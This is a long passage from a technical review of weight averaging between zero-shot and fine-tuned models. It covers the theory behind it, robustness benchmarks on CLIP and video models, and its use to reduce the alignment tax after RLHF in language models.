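The voting model can also explain why a weight average sometimes does better than an output ensemble. The difference comes from features that both parents use. In an output ensemble, a shared feature gets two votes and an unshared one gets one. In a weight average, a shared feature gets four votes, because averaging strengthens it both in the layer that selects features and in the classifier.

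Suppose each parent has 5 invariant and 20 spurious features, and the two share 4 invariant features but only 1 spurious one. In the output ensemble, the invariant features have 10 of the 50 votes, or 20%. In the weight average, they have 18 of 60, or 30%. At p = 0.9, the theory predicts 98.3% accuracy for the output ensemble and 99.2% for the weight average, and a simulation gave 98.9% and 99.9%. If the parents mostly shared spurious features, weight averaging would amplify those and could do worse.

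So the explanation works only if the parents share a larger fraction of their invariant features than of their spurious ones. Lin and colleagues think this is likely, because there are few invariant features to learn and many spurious ones to choose from, but they call this a conjecture.

As a first check, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and compared the two kinds of averaging. Weight averaging did better on the ImageNet shifts, where both parents should have learned the relevant invariant features. It did no better on four unrelated datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food, where the fine-tuned model should have learned few relevant features. This fits the conjecture, but the two groups of datasets differ in many other ways, and they did not measure the overlap directly.

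### When one parent is overconfident

Averaging works best when the parents' scores are on a similar scale. If we triple the second parent's scores in the brown dog example to (1.2, 0, 1.8), that parent's prediction doesn't change, but the average becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.9) and the averaged prediction is now camel.

Fine-tuning can create this kind of imbalance. Lin and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated, while the fine-tuned model was overconfident, especially under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was above 70%, but its accuracy was only 37%.

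The voting model represents overconfidence by multiplying all the fine-tuned parent's weights by λ. Its scores then grow by a factor of λ², because they depend on the product of two sets of weights. Once λ² exceeds 5, a one-vote lead in the fine-tuned parent outweighs all five of the zero-shot parent's votes, so the zero-shot parent can only break ties. For p = 0.9, the average's accuracy falls from 97.3% to about 93.5%. The average is still more accurate than either parent alone, but it has lost more than a third of the gain from averaging.

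This can be reconciled with the finding of Wortsman and colleagues that the zero-shot model has the larger margin under shift, because they fine-tuned only the last layer and averaged the margins over whole test sets. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned end to end and looked specifically at images that the zero-shot model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong. On those images, the fine-tuned model preferred its wrong answer more strongly, on average, than the zero-shot model preferred the right one, so the wrong answer can prevail when the two models are combined.

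Rescaling the final scores, the usual remedy for overconfidence, doesn't correct an imbalance in the earlier layers, and the team found that rescaling only the last layer gave no improvement. Their method, balanced averaging (BANG), instead changes the fine-tuning by using two standard techniques. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes. MixUp trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

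The table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/16. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy followed by average accuracy under the five shifts.

| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model alone | Averaged with zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 82.0 / 54.3 | 82.1 / 63.9 |
| MixUp | 83.0 / 56.8 | 81.5 / 64.7 |
| Both | 82.9 / 56.6 | 81.6 / 64.9 |

Using both techniques raised the averaged model's accuracy under distribution shift by 1.9 points and left its ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. The largest improvement was on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.2%.

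It is less clear that better calibration caused the improvement. The fine-tuned model also improved by 2.8 points under distribution shift, so the averaged model may have improved only because one of its parents did. Label smoothing alone is a cleaner comparison, since it improved the fine-tuned model by 0.5 points and the average by 0.9.

Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by giving the ordinary fine-tuned model less weight in every layer. This is equivalent to plain interpolation with α between 0.2 and 0.5, chosen separately for each shifted test set. It raised accuracy under shift to 64.1%, but a smaller α could also help for reasons other than calibration.

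### Bias, variance and covariance

Ramé and colleagues explain the benefits of averaging without referring to features. Imagine repeating the same training procedure many times with different random choices. For a given image, the bias is the gap between the correct answer and the mean prediction over all the runs. The variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how much two runs tend to stray in the same direction. If the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the answer, averaging the weights of M runs gives

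expected error = bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov + O(Δ²)

The last term, locality, depends on how far the models' weights are from their average. If this term is small, the weight average behaves like an output ensemble.

For two models, the formula without the locality term is bias² + ½·var + ½·cov. If the models always make the same predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging doesn't reduce the error. If their deviations are unrelated, the covariance is zero and averaging halves the variance. Averaging doesn't change the bias in either case. Ideally, the models would make different predictions but have weights that are close together, and these aims can conflict.

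The theory predicts that averaging helps with some shifts but not others. When the test images look unlike the training images, different runs are likely to disagree about them, so variance is a large part of the error. When the link between images and labels changes, all the runs make the same mistake, so most of the error is bias. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses at test time. In their tests on pictures of objects in several styles, averaging helped more when the models made different errors. Their formula linking variance to unfamiliar images relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks.

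They also argue that flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, don't account for the whole gain from averaging, though flatness may still help. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for such regions directly. In earlier DomainBed results that they cite, SAM raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5%, while averaging weights along one training run reached 66.9% on its own and 65.5% when combined with SAM. In their own test, SAM's solutions were about as flat as the averaged ones but less accurate on unfamiliar images.

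The decomposition doesn't apply directly to WiSE-FT because it assumes that all the models come from identically distributed training procedures. That assumption is reasonable for several fine-tuning runs with randomly chosen settings. But a zero-shot model hasn't been fine-tuned, so its bias can be quite different from the fine-tuned model's.

A similar calculation is still possible. Treat the zero-shot model as fixed, so that only fine-tuning is random, and leave out the locality term. Let b₀ and b₁ be the biases of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and v₁ the variance of the fine-tuned one. Then

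expected error = [(1 − α)·b₀ + α·b₁]² + α²·v₁

Averaging can now reduce bias as well as variance. For example, let b₀ = 0.3, b₁ = −0.1 and v₁ = 0.08. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models both have an expected error of 0.09. At α = 0.5, the biases partly cancel to 0.1 and the variance term falls to 0.02, so the average's expected error is 0.03. If both biases had the same sign, the magnitude of the average's bias would lie between theirs.

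This version fits WiSE-FT better and expresses the idea of complementary errors as an equation. However, a lower expected squared error doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a prediction can move closer to the correct answer and still give the wrong label.

### A different α for each image

If the better parent varies from image to image, the best α should vary too. Suppose the two models' errors are unbiased and independent, with variances v₀ for the zero-shot model and v₁ for the fine-tuned one. The error of their combined output is smallest at

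α = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

Now suppose that half the images have v₀ = 1 and v₁ = 3, and the other half have v₀ = 3 and v₁ = 1. The best α is 0.25 for the first half and 0.75 for the second, and using the best α for each image gives an expected error of 0.75. The best single α for all images is 0.5, which gives an expected error of 1. This matches the error from using the better parent for each image, but is a third higher than the error from using the best α for each image.

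Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) use a weighting of this kind in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. They collect training images that the zero-shot model gets wrong and measure how close each new image is to them. The closer it is, the more weight they give to the fine-tuned model's output. This makes sense because fine-tuning should help most on images like those it taught the model to classify correctly.

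Even a perfectly tuned fixed α is therefore a compromise. This fits the WiSE-FT results, where the best α for ImageNet was always higher than the best α for the shifts. The drawback of choosing α for each image is that both models have to run.

### Why shared labels matter

So far, both parents have solved the same classification problem. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) extends the theory to parents trained for different tasks, then tests averaging on language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) According to its Proposition 5.1, averaging helps more when the two tasks share a set of labels. This advantage shrinks as the parents' features overlap more.

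The proposition concerns a one-layer model in which all the features are weak, so each indicates the correct label only some of the time. The voting formula shows how the overlap matters. Suppose each parent uses n weak features and no invariant ones, and n_o of the features are common to both. Averaging the outputs changes the quantity inside F_p from (1 − p)·√n to

√2·(1 − p)·n / √(n + n_o)

The quantity grows by a factor of about 1.41 if the parents share no features and 1.15 if they share half. If they share all of them, it does not grow.

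Averaging can't help in this way when the parents have separate sets of labels. Suppose one model recognises digits and the other animals. The digit model's features don't help tell a cat from a dog, so averaging weakens the animal model's evidence without adding any. At best, the correct animal still gets the highest score. The same is true for digits, so the average can't beat both models at their own tasks. Changing α can only trade performance on one task for performance on the other.

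The PAINT results broadly fit this. At α = 0.5, the ViT-L/14 patched to read house numbers came close to the better parent on each task but beat it on neither. A trade-off can therefore be very favourable without a joint gain.

A shared set of labels is harder to define for a language model. The model chooses from the same vocabulary whether it is translating or following an instruction, but a good answer uses different words in each task. We can't tell from the proposition alone whether two language tasks are close enough for averaging to improve both.

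### What remains unproved for deep networks

The voting model assumes that features are separate and that a network either uses a feature or ignores it. Lin and colleagues connect the model to a two-layer network whose weights stay close to those of a pre-trained model. For such a network, the main difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs has the same form as in their simplified model. The argument assumes that fine-tuning causes little error from the network's non-linear parts. It has not been proved for a deep model such as CLIP, where many layers can change together.

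A direct test would require counting the invariant and spurious features that two real models share, which Lin and colleagues say is hard. Without those counts, researchers can explain a successful average by saying that the parents used different features, but they can't easily predict the success beforehand.

The decomposition by Ramé and colleagues has a similar gap, because its locality term gives no practical limit on how far apart the weights can be. None of these theories lets a researcher calculate, without testing, whether the average of a given zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one will beat both, or which α to use.

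## Where the vision results hold and where they weaken

Most of the evidence for averaging comes from CLIP-type models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on natural images. Later studies varied the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data, the training method and the kind of test. Averaging did well in many of these studies, though some of the comparisons are less conclusive than they look.

### Other pre-training and fine-tuning data

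Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, reversed the usual experiment. They mostly started with models that could already classify ImageNet, fine-tuned each one on a small shifted dataset, and tested it on other shifted datasets. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight such datasets. Five are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three, ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C, consist of altered ImageNet photographs. The alterations in ImageNet-C are corruptions such as changes in brightness and contrast.

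Each dataset takes one turn as the fine-tuning set. The score after tuning on dataset i, called the robustness improvement, is the average change in accuracy on the other seven:

RIᵢ = (1/7) · Σ_{j≠i} [Aᵢ(j) − A₀(j)]

where A₀(j) is the starting model's accuracy on dataset j and Aᵢ(j) is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on i. The table gives this score, in percentage points, for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with strong data augmentation and regularisation.

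| Method | Mean of all eight | Tuned on ImageNetV2 | Tuned on ImageNet-A | Tuned on ImageNet-R | Tuned on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | 2.9 | −4.0 | 2.8 | −2.7 |
| Last layer only | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
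| Average of four models | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

WiSE-FT beat plain fine-tuning on all eight datasets except ImageNetV2. When the model was tuned on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, plain fine-tuning lowered performance, while WiSE-FT raised it. This model wasn't trained on captions, so the benefit isn't specific to CLIP. The best method also averages weights, giving equal shares to the starting model and three fine-tuned versions (plain, elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting). It gains another 0.3 points over WiSE-FT but needs three training runs.

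Models with more pre-training data did worse after plain fine-tuning on small datasets. Before fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned images, averaged 61.5% on the eight datasets, while a similar model pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K averaged 57.8%. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model lost so much accuracy on the other datasets that it fell below models with less pre-training. OpenAI's CLIP model, pre-trained on 400 million images, also lost accuracy severely. Hwang and colleagues saw the same severe loss after pre-training on 400 million LAION images but not after pre-training on 100 million, and they didn't see it in the supervised models they tested.

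For the LAION-2B models, fine-tuning only the last layer gave the best score, ahead of averaging. Part of the reason may be that the score leaves out the dataset used for fine-tuning. A method that barely changes the model scores near zero, which is a good result when other methods lose accuracy. Averaging with α = 0 would score exactly zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Judging whether averaging offers a good compromise for these models also requires knowing how much each method improved accuracy on the fine-tuning data.

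Zero-shot CLIP performs poorly on the animal photographs in iWildCam, and averaging has had mixed results there. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* adds ViT-B/16 results on iWildCam and on the satellite images in FMoW. The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for FMoW. Under shift, the FMoW figure is accuracy in the worst region.

| Model | iWildCam, reference | iWildCam, shifted | FMoW, reference | FMoW, shifted |
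|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |

The best α was 0.8 for iWildCam and 0.9 for FMoW, both well above the default of 0.5. The tuned average beat plain fine-tuning on both measures on FMoW, but even the tuned average did worse than plain fine-tuning on iWildCam. However, the plain fine-tuning figures come from another paper, and that fine-tuned model is probably not the one used in the averages, because then α = 1, which is plain fine-tuning, would have beaten α = 0.8 on iWildCam. These mixed results make it risky to use α = 0.5 without testing it when zero-shot accuracy is low.

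### Changing the training instead

Wortsman and colleagues found that lower learning rates, early stopping and penalties on weight changes all fell short of the curve produced by varying α. Two methods introduced over the next two years changed the fine-tuning procedure more.

Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). It trains the last layer on its own first, then trains the whole network. To see why the order matters, write w_c for the last layer's vector for class c, p_c for the probability the model gives that class, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the image's features g(x) is

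Σ_{c≠y} p_c · (w_c − w_y)

The weights p_c add up to 1 − p_y. With a random last layer and 1,000 classes, they add up to about 0.999, and the vectors w_c carry no information. The first steps of training therefore change the features a lot in arbitrary directions. If the last layer has already learned to give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the weights add up to only 0.1, so the features change less. This difference should matter less for CLIP, because its last layer can start from captions instead of random numbers. In the benchmark of Hwang and colleagues, LP-FT's mean score of 2.3 was better than plain fine-tuning's 1.3 but worse than WiSE-FT's 3.6.

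*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal et al., 2023) proposed FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with its pre-training loss. FLYP turns each label into a caption and trains both encoders to match images to captions. The class vectors still come from the text encoder instead of a separate set of last-layer weights. Fine-tuning therefore continues CLIP's pre-training on new pairs of images and captions.

The sparse-autoencoder paper compares FLYP and several newer methods on ViT-B/16. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and shifted accuracy is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch.

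| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on representation changes | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

FLYP beat WiSE-FT by 0.9 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 3.8 points under shift. SAE-FT, the paper's own method, did better on both. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a ladder or red paint. The method trains the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's representations, freezes it, and adds two penalties to the fine-tuning loss:

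λ₁ · ‖Δr − W_d·Δs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) · Σ_{k inactive before} |s_k|

Here Δr is the change in the image's representation, Δs is the change in its feature activations, W_d turns activations back into a representation, and p is the number of features in the dictionary. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages the model from using features that were inactive for that image in the zero-shot model. The model can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active. In one example, the zero-shot model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After fine-tuning, it still detected the schooner feature but gave more weight to the pirate-ship feature.

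SAE-FT uses the final fine-tuned weights without averaging them, and it leads the α = 0.5 average by only 0.2 points under shift. Its ImageNet accuracy is stronger evidence that it beats the curve. In the results of Wortsman and colleagues, this model's ImageNet accuracy peaked at 82.6%, and the values of α near that peak reduced accuracy under shift. SAE-FT reached 82.9% without that reduction.

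But the WiSE-FT figures, copied from Wortsman and colleagues, come from a different fine-tuned model, which scored 36.7% on ImageNet-A, compared with 44.5% for the plainly fine-tuned model in the newer table. Averaging that stronger model might have produced a better curve, as balanced averaging did by improving the fine-tuned model being averaged. Averaging SAE-FT itself with the zero-shot model would also be a useful test.

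The simpler penalty in the table does almost as well without an autoencoder. It adds λ·‖Δr‖² to the loss, which keeps the final image representations close to those of the zero-shot model. A squared penalty on the weights did not reach the curve, which suggests that limiting changes in the model's representations may be more useful than limiting changes in its weights.

### When a rival beats only one point on the curve

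*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) also compared WiSE-FT with newer methods. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT reached 82.5% on ImageNet and averaged 66.6% on three shifted test sets (ImageNetV2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R), the highest average in the comparison. TPGM, which limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights, came closest with an average of 65.5%, and it scored 82.9% on ImageNet.

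The result was different on the smaller ViT-B/32, where TPGM beat WiSE-FT both on ImageNet (74.1% vs. 70.2%) and under distribution shift (56.9% vs. 56.1%). Plain fine-tuning scored 74.9% and 56.0%, so WiSE-FT appears to have lost almost 5 points on ImageNet while gaining only 0.1 under shift.

The paper doesn't state α, but its measurements of weight changes allow an estimate, because interpolation moves the weights α times as far as fine-tuning does. Relative to the size of the original weights, the distance was 0.38 for the fine-tuned ViT-B/32 and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. If both figures involve the same fine-tuned model, α was about 0.08/0.38, or 0.21. This is much closer to the zero-shot model than the usual default and would explain the low ImageNet accuracy. TPGM beat WiSE-FT at this one α, but a larger α might have done better.

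Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh avoided this problem by comparing their method with the whole curve. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), they used a model that turns videos and written descriptions into vectors, so that a search can find the video closest to a description. The model was good at finding scenes and objects but poor at telling a clip from the same clip played backwards. Ordinary training on pairs of forward and reversed clips made it better at telling them apart but worse at finding scenes and objects.

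They added two terms to the training loss. The keep loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between each output vector and the original model's output for the same input. The other term teaches direction. Let s(v, t) be the similarity between clip v and description t, and let ṽ be the reversed clip. The pair-margin loss pushes up

m = s(v, t) − s(ṽ, t)

so that the description matches the forward clip better than the reversed one, and it does the equivalent for the reversed clip's description. An alternative, the diff loss, aligns the difference between the two video vectors with the difference between the two text vectors.

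The main experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Interpolation multiplies this addition by α. The table's first two columns show the percentage of searches in which the right clip came first. The last column shows mean average precision, a ranking score, for telling opposite actions apart on EPIC, a benchmark not used in training.

| Model | General searches | Searches including reversed clips | Opposite actions |
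|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary training | 54.7 | 57.8 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary training, averaged at α = 0.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 70.2 |
| Keep loss and diff loss | 58.3 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| Keep loss and pair-margin loss | 58.4 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

The averaged model beat both models it was averaged from in the first two columns but lost more than 5 points on the new skill in the third. At equal general accuracy, the model trained with the pair-margin loss was 2.4 points above the averaging curve on searches including reversed clips (95% interval, 1.0 to 3.9) and 3.9 points above it on opposite actions. The model trained with the diff loss lay on the curve. A training method can therefore beat averaging, but even one designed for the task may only match it.

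Oyama and colleagues also trained a model with the pair-margin loss but without the keep loss, and interpolated it with the original. The averaged model came within one point of their full method on searches including reversed clips and on opposite actions, and scored 58.9 on general searches. The full method's advantage over the first curve therefore came largely from teaching the new skill better. When the fine-tuned model had learned the skill in the same way, averaging preserved general ability about as well as the keep loss did.

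The choice between the keep loss and averaging is then mostly practical. The keep loss gives a finished model in one run, while averaging lets the user choose the balance after training. Both need tuning, and the team chose α and the strengths of the new losses on test data. A selection rule applied to 450 held-out clips picked the same loss settings, but only by a tie-break, because the candidates scored almost equally.

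These experiments also support the idea that a model's outputs matter more than the size of its weight changes. Across 28 model variants, general search accuracy correlated at 0.92 with how close the video vectors stayed to the original ones, and at −0.47 with how far the weights had moved. A penalty on weight changes kept the weights about three times closer to the original than averaging did (a distance of 0.37 versus 1.07), but general accuracy was lower (56.6 versus 58.9). This may help explain why such penalties fell short of the curve for CLIP. But as Oyama and colleagues note, earlier work on fine-tuning CLIP found that matching only the final-layer features wasn't enough, so this may not hold for every model and task.

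### Natural shifts and deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack is a different kind of test from the natural shifts. A program uses the model's gradients to search for a tiny change δ to the image x that makes the model wrong:

max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this limit lets each colour value change by at most four steps. The altered picture looks almost the same to a person.

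Chopra and colleagues ran such an attack on ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column combines ImageNet-A with a similar set of hard photographs, ImageNet-A-Plus.

| Method | ImageNet | Three natural shifts | ImageNet under attack | Hard natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
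| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 66.6 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 68.5 | 51.5 | 33.6 | 15.4 |
| GRACE | 82.3 | 63.1 | 32.4 | 34.0 |

Under adversarial attack, the averaged model and the zero-shot and fine-tuned models it combines all had zero accuracy, so averaging had no resistance to recover. PMG-AFT and GRACE, the paper's own method, both train on attacked images. PMG-AFT gained resistance but lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary images. GRACE kept its ImageNet accuracy but scored 3.5 points below WiSE-FT under natural shift and 16 points below it on the hard natural photographs.

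The attack was one component of AutoAttack, which normally combines several attacks. A fuller test might lower the scores of PMG-AFT and GRACE. WiSE-FT would still be vulnerable, since one successful attack is enough to show that a model is.

Chopra and colleagues link the vulnerability to sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. On ViT-B/32, averaging reduced sharpness only slightly, from 3.5 × 10⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁴, while GRACE reduced it to 1.6 × 10⁴. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because GRACE also trained on attacked images. It also remains to be tested whether a model trained on attacked images keeps its resistance when averaged with the zero-shot model.

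### Accuracy on unrelated datasets

The same paper reports results for models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on eight other datasets, including cars, flowers, pets and satellite images. With ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT was 2.8 points less accurate than plain fine-tuning, which seems to count against averaging. The other available results favour averaging. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Study and model | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT |
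|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, ViT-B/16, eight datasets | 64.9 | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Chopra and colleagues, ViT-B/32, eight datasets | 59.3 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, ViT-B/16, four datasets | 86.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |

The plain fine-tuning figure in the first row is unusual. Training on ImageNet apparently improved ViT-B/16 on unrelated datasets by 6.6 points, including a rise of almost 14 points on satellite images. In the same paper, ViT-B/32 lost about 4 points on those satellite images. The two ViT-B/16 studies also differ on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, where plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.7 points in one study and lowered it by 3.9 in the other.

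With ViT-B/16, averaging improved on the zero-shot model on all eight datasets. It fell short of fine-tuning because it undid part of the improvement fine-tuning had made on these datasets. With ViT-B/32, the averaged model beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all eight. Until another team reproduces the ViT-B/16 result, it is weak evidence that averaging harms accuracy on unrelated data, but it does show that averaging loses some accuracy when fine-tuning has improved performance on that data.

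### Is the forgetting reversible?

When a fine-tuned model does worse on an old task, it may have lost the necessary information or may still have it but use it badly. Averaging its weights with the zero-shot model's is a simple test, since it involves no new training data. However, the zero-shot model still has the old ability, so a recovery doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model had kept it. It is more useful to check whether the old ability returns while the new one stays.

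The video results largely pass this test. Averaging restored general search accuracy and improved searches that included reversed clips, though the model lost some of its ability to tell opposite actions apart.

CLIP's internal representations also partially recover. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* measured how similarly two models represent the same images, on a scale where 1 means identical except for rotation and overall size. Fine-tuning reduced similarity to the zero-shot model to 0.40, and averaging the weights raised it to 0.83. Averaging the two models' representations instead gave 0.67. But the weight-averaged model kept only 43% of the zero-shot model's individual autoencoder features, up from 19% after fine-tuning. The simple penalty on representation changes kept 67% and gave almost the same accuracy under shift, so a model can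 be robust without preserving most of the original features.

Fine-tuning sometimes preserves the information in a model but distorts its final scores. Hwang and colleagues cite Mai and colleagues (2024), who studied models fine-tuned on only some of their classes. Much of the accuracy lost on the missing classes came from badly calibrated logits, and adjusting the logits afterwards recovered a substantial part of it. Poor calibration is easier to reverse than the loss of features.

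An ability that appears during fine-tuning and then fades is harder to test this way. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tracked several abilities throughout training, mostly with pictures of birds. Their P1 measure tests whether the model can match a picture to a caption containing the species name. P3 uses captions that leave out the name and describe the bird's attributes, such as colour and markings. They also tested models on species absent from the fine-tuning data. For models trained on CUB, a set of 200 bird species, these were 348 classes from a second bird collection.

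The two abilities can change in opposite directions. On ImageNet, Onda and colleagues fine-tuned six models on captions containing both class names and attributes. The median P1 score rose from 79.7% to 85.8%, while the median P3 score fell from 29.9% to 28.1%, a decline that a test using only class names would not have detected.

In one bird model fine-tuned on names alone, P3 on the unseen species rose from about 13.9% to a peak of between 15.6% and 17.7%, depending on the run shown, but the gain had almost vanished by the final model, the checkpoint with the best P1 score. Both the zero-shot model and the final model therefore score below the peak. An average of their weights that scored 13.9% would have recovered the original ability but none of the lost gain. Testing whether the later loss is reversible requires comparing the average with the peak-P3 checkpoint as well as with the two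 models it combines.

Onda and colleagues also examined one case where P3 declined after its peak. The images had become more similar to both the correct description and a competing wrong one, but the similarity to the wrong one had grown more. The image vectors alone still separated the species well. In this case, at least, much of the visual information had survived, and the problem was in how the model matched it to text.

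## Recovering capability in aligned language models

Because a pre-trained language model may follow instructions badly, the success of averaging in vision is a reason to try it on language models but not much evidence that it will work. The argument for trying it rests on four premises:

1. There is no barrier between the weights before and after alignment training, so the models along the line still work.
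2. The earlier model still has the ability that alignment training weakened.
3. The behaviour that alignment training added survives dilution. A model with half of the weight change should still follow instructions reasonably well.
4. The two models make different errors on the same task. This matters only if the average is to beat both parents. A good compromise doesn't require it.

The absence of a barrier can't be taken for granted, since Juneja and colleagues found large barriers between text classifiers that shared a pre-trained starting point. The premise about lost ability needs care too. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

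tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θ₁)

where Φ is a score on general tasks, θ₀ the model before alignment training and θ₁ the model after it. If the tax is positive, the earlier model has something to contribute. But a lower score needn't mean that the model has forgotten anything. Sun and colleagues list other possible causes, including the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and sensitivity to the benchmark. A model that declines to answer a question it could answer also scores lower, and averaging might then raise the score just by making the model refuse less.

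### What corresponds to what

| Vision | Language models |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | The pre-trained model, or the instruction-tuned model before learning from human feedback |
| Fine-tuned model | The model after alignment training |
| Accuracy on the reference distribution | Reward, win rate or a score for following instructions |
| Accuracy under distribution shift | Scores on tasks outside the alignment training, such as translation |
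| Calibration error | The same formula, applied to multiple-choice questions |
| Effective robustness | No established counterpart |

PAINT is a closer precedent for aligned language models than WiSE-FT, because the skill to be added and the skills to be kept are separate tasks. In PAINT's terms, alignment is the patching task, and skills such as reading and translation are the supported tasks.

Effective robustness doesn't carry over to language models because it needs a baseline function, which Taori and colleagues could fit to many ImageNet models. Nobody has established a similar curve that predicts a model's translation score from its reward, and rewards from different reward models aren't on a common scale. Researchers can therefore report how much of a score averaging recovers, but not how much of that recovery exceeds what a standard model would show.

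The choice of earlier model, θ₀, affects the results most, and the two main studies differ in this choice. If θ₀ has already been instruction-tuned, both models being averaged can hold a conversation, and averaging dilutes only the last stage of training. Averaging with a θ₀ that has only been pre-trained dilutes all the training that made the later model an assistant.

### The first direct test

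*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023; published at EMNLP 2024) used the milder setting. It tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on shared ChatGPT conversations to get θ₀, then trained that model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers to get θ₁. Yong Lin also led the work on spurious features behind the voting model.

Their main training method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored them. The team fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and started the next round with the result. They measured the alignment tax on three kinds of task:

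- common-sense and multiple-choice questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), scored by accuracy
- reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
- translation from French to English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation

As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell, much as effective robustness did when Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image networks. The alignment tax therefore depends on how long training runs, so early stopping is an obvious remedy to try.

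Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds, and with several methods that restrict training. They penalised the distance from θ₀, using either the sum of the absolute weight changes or the sum of their squares. They also tried LoRA, distillation and a moving average of the weights. For plain averaging, they interpolated only the linear layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights.

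Every method reduced both the alignment tax and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods across their settings, which matches what Wortsman and colleagues found for early stopping and weight penalties. The evidence is a set of trade-off curves for one small model, so it supports the ranking of the methods better than any estimate of how large averaging's advantage is.

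The comparison may have put the penalties at a disadvantage. The team collected the best answers from an ordinary run and fine-tuned θ₀ on them with each penalty added, so the penalised models didn't go through their own rounds of sampling. A penalty applied throughout the full procedure might have done better.

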